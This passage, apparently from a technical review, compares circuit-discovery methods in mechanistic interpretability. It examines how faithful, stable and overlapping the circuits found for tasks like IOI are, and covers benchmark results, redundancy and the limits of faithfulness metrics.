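| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
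| New edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was a clear winner. The hybrid ensemble had the best CPR, and they highlight the new edge selection for its CMD.

The official comparison may overstate the new methods' gains, because it seems to set their results on the private test set against baselines from the public one. Arad and colleagues list EAP-IG scores, such as a CMD of 0.08 on MCQA in Qwen, that match those Mondorf and colleagues report for the public test set. The table uses the better EAP-IG scores that Mondorf and colleagues give for the private test set. With these as the baseline, the new edge selection doesn't beat EAP-IG on any of the six scores in the table, and the ensemble's clear gains are all in CPR.

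A higher CPR doesn't mean that a circuit represents the model more accurately. The ensemble's CPR of 2.43 on IOI means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits prefer the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model does. The ensemble is good at finding helpful edges and leaving out harmful ones, which is useful for some purposes but not for explaining how the full model behaves.

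Nikankin and colleagues' exact optimisation found edge sets with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. They take this to mean that the problem lies in the scores themselves, so a better scoring rule could still improve faithfulness. RelP would be an obvious candidate.

Arad and colleagues acknowledge that the competition didn't compare running times. Their tables list a method that trains a mask for 1,000 steps alongside one that needs a few gradient passes.

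### Learning which heads matter together

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the backup heads hide the importance of the name movers in the IOI circuit. When they patched the name movers as a group, the effect was 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads. When they also held selected later components at their original values, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backup heads' effect fell to 0.60.

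Their method, JuntaLearner, uses this idea to learn a ranking of heads. It repeatedly draws a set of heads, patches them all at once, and makes heads from sets with large effects more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large and shrink during training. The number of training steps doesn't have to grow with the number of heads, but each step still runs the model.

Besides faithfulness, they measure how much of the task score disappears when they patch the circuit itself. A second measure subtracts the average damage that this does to other tasks. If patching an IOI circuit removes 90% of the IOI score and an average of 20% on four other tasks, the result is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A circuit full of generic heads would score badly on this second measure, which makes it a natural test for IFR. They summarise each measure on a logarithmic scale of circuit size, so that small circuits count for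 more.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the method on five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the tasks, it scored higher than EAP, EAP-IG and Matryoshka Attribution, a 2026 method, on every measure they used. On MIB's public test set, a single run without tuning also had a better CMD than the circuits released for Matryoshka Attribution. The main experiments did not include RelP, IFR or CD-T.

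## Can different circuits be equally faithful?

Two methods can select different components for the same task and still produce circuits that both work. In CircuitKIT, for example, CD-T's top-ranked components included none of the canonical IOI heads, yet its circuit kept most of the task score. There are three possible explanations for a result like this, and more than one can be true at once:

- Method error: noisy scores lead a method to include edges that don't matter and leave out some that do.
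- Redundancy: the model has several sets of components that can each do the task.
- A weak test: a circuit can score well without working the way the full model does.

Almost all the evidence comes from patching-based methods and learned masks. Only one of the studies below includes a relevance method, and none includes CD-T or IFR.

### Two disjoint circuits in a model with three components

The IOI backup name movers are a clear case of redundancy because they take over when researchers ablate the name movers. A model with three components shows how redundancy can produce two working circuits that don't overlap.

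Suppose component A writes the answer by itself, while B and C can write it together but only add what A has left out. Let a, b and c be 1 when a component is intact and 0 when it is ablated. The task score is:

m = a + (1 − a)bc

The full model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0. The circuit {A} scores 1 + 0 = 1, and the circuit {B, C} scores 0 + 1 = 1. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 1, and their overlap is 0.

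| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP formula | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG formula with many steps | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Exact patching finds nothing because ablating any one component leaves the score at 1. The gradient in the intact model is also zero for all three. EAP-IG finds all three because it averages the gradient over weaker versions of the model, where A alone is not yet enough for a score of 1. A search like ACDC's returns {B, C} if it tests A first and {A} if it tests B or C first.

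In the intact model, A produces the whole answer, so {A} describes how the model normally works, while {B, C} describes what it would do without A. Faithfulness can't distinguish between the two circuits, because testing {B, C} means ablating A, which causes B and C to produce the answer.

### How much does one method disagree with itself?

A difference between the circuits found by two methods means little if each method's own circuits vary just as much between runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-than and subject–verb agreement, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and reran the search on each sample. The average Jaccard overlap between two circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 when they generated new datasets and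 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than writing new ones did, probably because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with some repeated, so it acts like a smaller dataset. An overlap of 0.56 to 0.80 is therefore a rough guide to how much one method varies. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

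Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 Small, the exact measured effect of patching an edge typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. EAP's estimates varied more, often by more than their average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces an improved version of EAP-IG that substantially reduces the variation between samples, so part of that variation must be method error. The paper attributes the variation between rephrased prompts to the model's tendency to use different circuits for different sentence templates.

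Arbitrary choices in the search also change which circuit is found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC tests the heads within each layer. The resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges and had 174 in common. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges but had only 302 in common. EAP's circuits changed when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts, although this doesn't change the task.

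Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of EAP in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On Greater-than, two circuits with 10 and 28 edges shared only three, yet they gave different answers from the full model on almost the same share of prompts (20% and 19%). On IOI, however, the seven circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that fail this badly is not evidence of redundancy.

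### Two IOI circuits with 4% overlap

Chen and colleagues provide the most striking evidence for redundancy. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges of the model to keep, and added a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit it had already found. In GPT-2, this produced two IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit preferred the right name on 100% of prompts, but the two shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks and task groupings, the overlap between two circuits was 5% to 11%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

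The two IOI circuits share 96 edges, about twice the roughly 46 expected for random circuits of the same sizes, although the researchers describe this overlap as close to chance.

Both circuits may depend heavily on the edges they share. If the two circuits were independent, like {A} and {B, C}, removing one should leave the other able to do the task. But when Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, which is no better than guessing between the two names. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, so the second circuit probably depends on some of the 96 removed edges. Or the second circuit may still work by itself, but the rest of the model interferes with it.

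Repeated runs also suggest that the circuits share a core. In 20 runs that differed only in their random starting values, the IOI circuits averaged 987 edges, and all of them shared 20 edges. Twenty random circuits of that size would almost certainly share none. With the overlap penalty, the number of shared edges fell to 11, but a circuit of only 11 shared edges still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

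Chen and colleagues then searched those 11 edges for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%, which form a single path:

1. The token embeddings feed MLP block 0.
2. MLP block 0 feeds the value input of head 10.7.
3. Head 10.7 writes to the output.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the full model it lowers the logit of the right answer. It probably succeeds here through a shortcut. Its query and key inputs are zero, which should make it spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the logits of both names, but lower "John" more because "John" appears twice. The three edges would therefore give the higher logit to whichever name appears less often, which is a poor description of how the full model does the task. In the full model, cutting the head's connection to the output leaves accuracy at 99.8%.

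This example favours the explanation that the test is too weak. It also makes the low overlap harder to interpret, because most of the accuracy of a thousand-edge circuit may come from a few edges.

The paper's conclusion that no component is indispensable is too strong for IOI as a whole. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges, their search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It found good circuits without those edges only after the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names. This suggests that the model has several ways to handle particular sentence templates, but it doesn't show that two fully separate circuits can handle all of them.

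### Accuracy allows more circuits than a stricter target

Chen and colleagues also prove that large models can contain circuits with little overlap. They assume that the output is approximately the sum of the edges' contributions. A large model has so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same total. The totals don't have to match exactly, because the answer stays the same as long as the right name still scores highest.

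Different circuits can score equally well on accuracy much more easily than on faithfulness. Suppose 40 edges each add 0.1 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. Any 10 of them give a logit difference of 1, which is enough to choose the right name. The 40 edges can be split into four disjoint circuits with perfect accuracy, but each has a faithfulness of 0.25.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with edge pruning supports this. They trained the method's mask either on the task answer alone or to match the full model's probabilities for every token, and ran both versions from several random starts.

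| Task | Training target | Average edges | Lowest overlap between two runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task answer | 320 | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| IOI | All token probabilities | 499 | 0.34 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | Task answer | 1,749 | 0.11 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | All token probabilities | 3,428 | 0.34 | 88.3% |

The stricter target made the circuits much more alike. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but on IOI chance would explain an overlap of less than 0.01. Evidently, many of the different circuits that pass an accuracy test would fail a test of whether they reproduce more of the model's behaviour. But an overlap of 0.34 is still low, so the choice of target can't fully explain why the circuits differ.

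### Do different circuits use the same mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. They used a copying task in which the model sees six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and has to predict the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

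Two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.79 on average in the smallest model and only 0.39 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less. But when the researchers tested a circuit on a new sample from the same band, it reached 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its original sample.

Several results suggest that the circuits share a mechanism:

- Edges that ACDC selected for only one condition raised accuracy on the others 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
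- In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuit's accuracy.
- In the same four models, the researchers replaced the internal state at the last position with one from a prompt in another band. The model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

The edges that appeared in all five conditions were not enough by themselves. In the largest model, they kept only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. The shared mechanism therefore seems to need some edges that ACDC finds in most runs but not all.

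To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers with two separate mechanisms. A token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied, either copying from the prompt or recalling an answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.577 when the researchers tested them on the other rule. Overlap and transfer both showed the difference in these transformers, whereas in the Pythia models only overlap suggested one.

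Method error and interchangeable edges explain these results better than separate mechanisms do. Removing a circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six, so the model had no independent backup. The researchers conclude that their data show noisy extraction and several valid sets of edges, but don't establish that the model has several independent pathways.

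The way researchers test a circuit can hide this variety. If they keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, many different edge circuits become the same component circuit. For the edges found in all five conditions, keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. CD-T selects whole heads, so its circuits are always tested in this more lenient way. Two CD-T circuits could look identical even if the important connections between their heads were different.

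### A different circuit can be a worse one

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on the copying task, with the same number of edges as ACDC. In the four larger models, its overlap with ACDC was 0.28 to 0.42. But EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC to keep even half the accuracy.

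The simplest explanation for the low overlap here is that the edges selected with EAP-IG were poor. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages EAP-IG, because the researchers took its highest-scoring edges without requiring them to form connected paths. The greedy search that Hanna and colleagues recommend avoids this problem and might have done better. The result applies to EAP-IG's scores combined with this selection rule, and to copying in Pythia models.

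### Does faithfulness pick the better circuit?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness correctly ranks circuits of the same size. They used IOI, Greater-than, docstring completion and an acronym task, plus ten tasks from InterpBench, whose models have known circuits.

For each circuit, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence from the full model. They then used 100 other prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (for Greater-than, how often it gave a valid year). A pair of circuits counts as misranked when the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second measure.

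The researchers ran each method 30 times on different prompts. Edge-SP is another method that learns a mask. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks in ordinary language models. Its columns show what replaced the edges outside the circuit when the researchers measured faithfulness.

| Method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
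| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The first column overstates the practical problem. The worse circuit in each misranked pair was behind by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, or about one or two of the 100 test prompts. Many of these pairs may be too close for the test to rank reliably.

Zero ablation can cause much larger mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers made alternative circuits by swapping components in and out of circuits found by hand. On Greater-than, zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by an average of 26 percentage points. Ablation with values from other prompts misranked 4%.

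Geng and colleagues argue that faithfulness fails because ablation gives the remaining components unusual inputs. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the affected groups of connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, so some close rankings would probably have flipped by chance, but the result suggests the ranking often depends on a few inputs from outside the circuit.

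The InterpBench results show a more basic limit, which is that even a perfect faithfulness score doesn't identify one particular set of edges. On seven of the ten tasks, EAP-IG produced between 25 and 30 different circuits whose average agreement with the full model rounded to 100%. They all had the same number of edges as the known circuit, so at most one per task could match it exactly, and each of the others must have left out at least one of its edges. These omissions may not be serious errors, because the known circuits in this test include every outgoing edge of each component, and some of those edges may do nothing.

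The second measure has the same limitation as faithfulness, since it also ablates everything outside the circuit. It can show that one circuit reproduces the model's answers better than another, but not that the intact model uses that circuit. In the three-component example, {A} and {B, C} would get the same score on both measures.

### Where a relevance method and a patching method disagree

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared RelP with EAP-IG on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of components, either heads and MLP blocks or individual MLP neurons. A task's circuit was the set of components selected on at least half of 1,000 prompts.

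The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 for heads and MLP blocks. The method used is therefore a better predictor of what a circuit contains than the task studied.

An overlap of 0.23 is also well below the 0.56 to 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for EAP-IG alone. Their circuits consisted of edges, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Part of it may come from how Li and Subramani ran the methods. They calculated RelP's coefficients on the counterfactual prompt, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients between the two prompts. They also used the version of RelP that freezes the attention weights.

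They tested the circuits in three ways:

| Measure, for heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Necessity: extra accuracy lost compared with ablating a random set, as a share of the full model's accuracy | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost compared with ablating other tasks' circuits | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |

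EAP-IG's circuits look far more important, but ablating them damaged other tasks almost as much as the target task, because they contain many MLP blocks that the model needs for everything. In the Gemma 2 models, more than 93% of their components were MLP blocks.

This also makes the necessity score hard to interpret. The random set is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit but none of the same ones. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components would include about 22 of them, leaving too few to build a matching set.

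The neuron circuits offer a fairer comparison. Ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task more than ablating another task's circuit did, by 29 percentage points with EAP-IG and 27 with RelP. Necessity was also similar for the two methods, at 0.57 for EAP-IG and 0.52 for RelP in Gemma 2 2B, and 0.41 and 0.50 respectively in the instruction-tuned version. The main weakness was consistency, since only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt were in the task circuit with either method.

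So a relevance method and a patching method can find mostly different neurons that matter about equally. It seems more likely that each method finds part of a larger mechanism and misses other parts than that the two circuits are redundant, as in the three-component example. In that example, ablating either {A} or {B, C} alone does no damage, but here ablating either method's circuit did considerable damage.

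Li and Subramani's main tests ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, so they don't show whether either circuit could do the task by itself. Researchers could take small CD-T and EAP circuits of equal size for IOI, test each with the rest of the model ablated, then ablate the two circuits separately and together. If the circuits are redundant, the model should still do the task when either one is ablated, but not when both are. If each contains a different part of one mechanism, ablating either should hurt performance.
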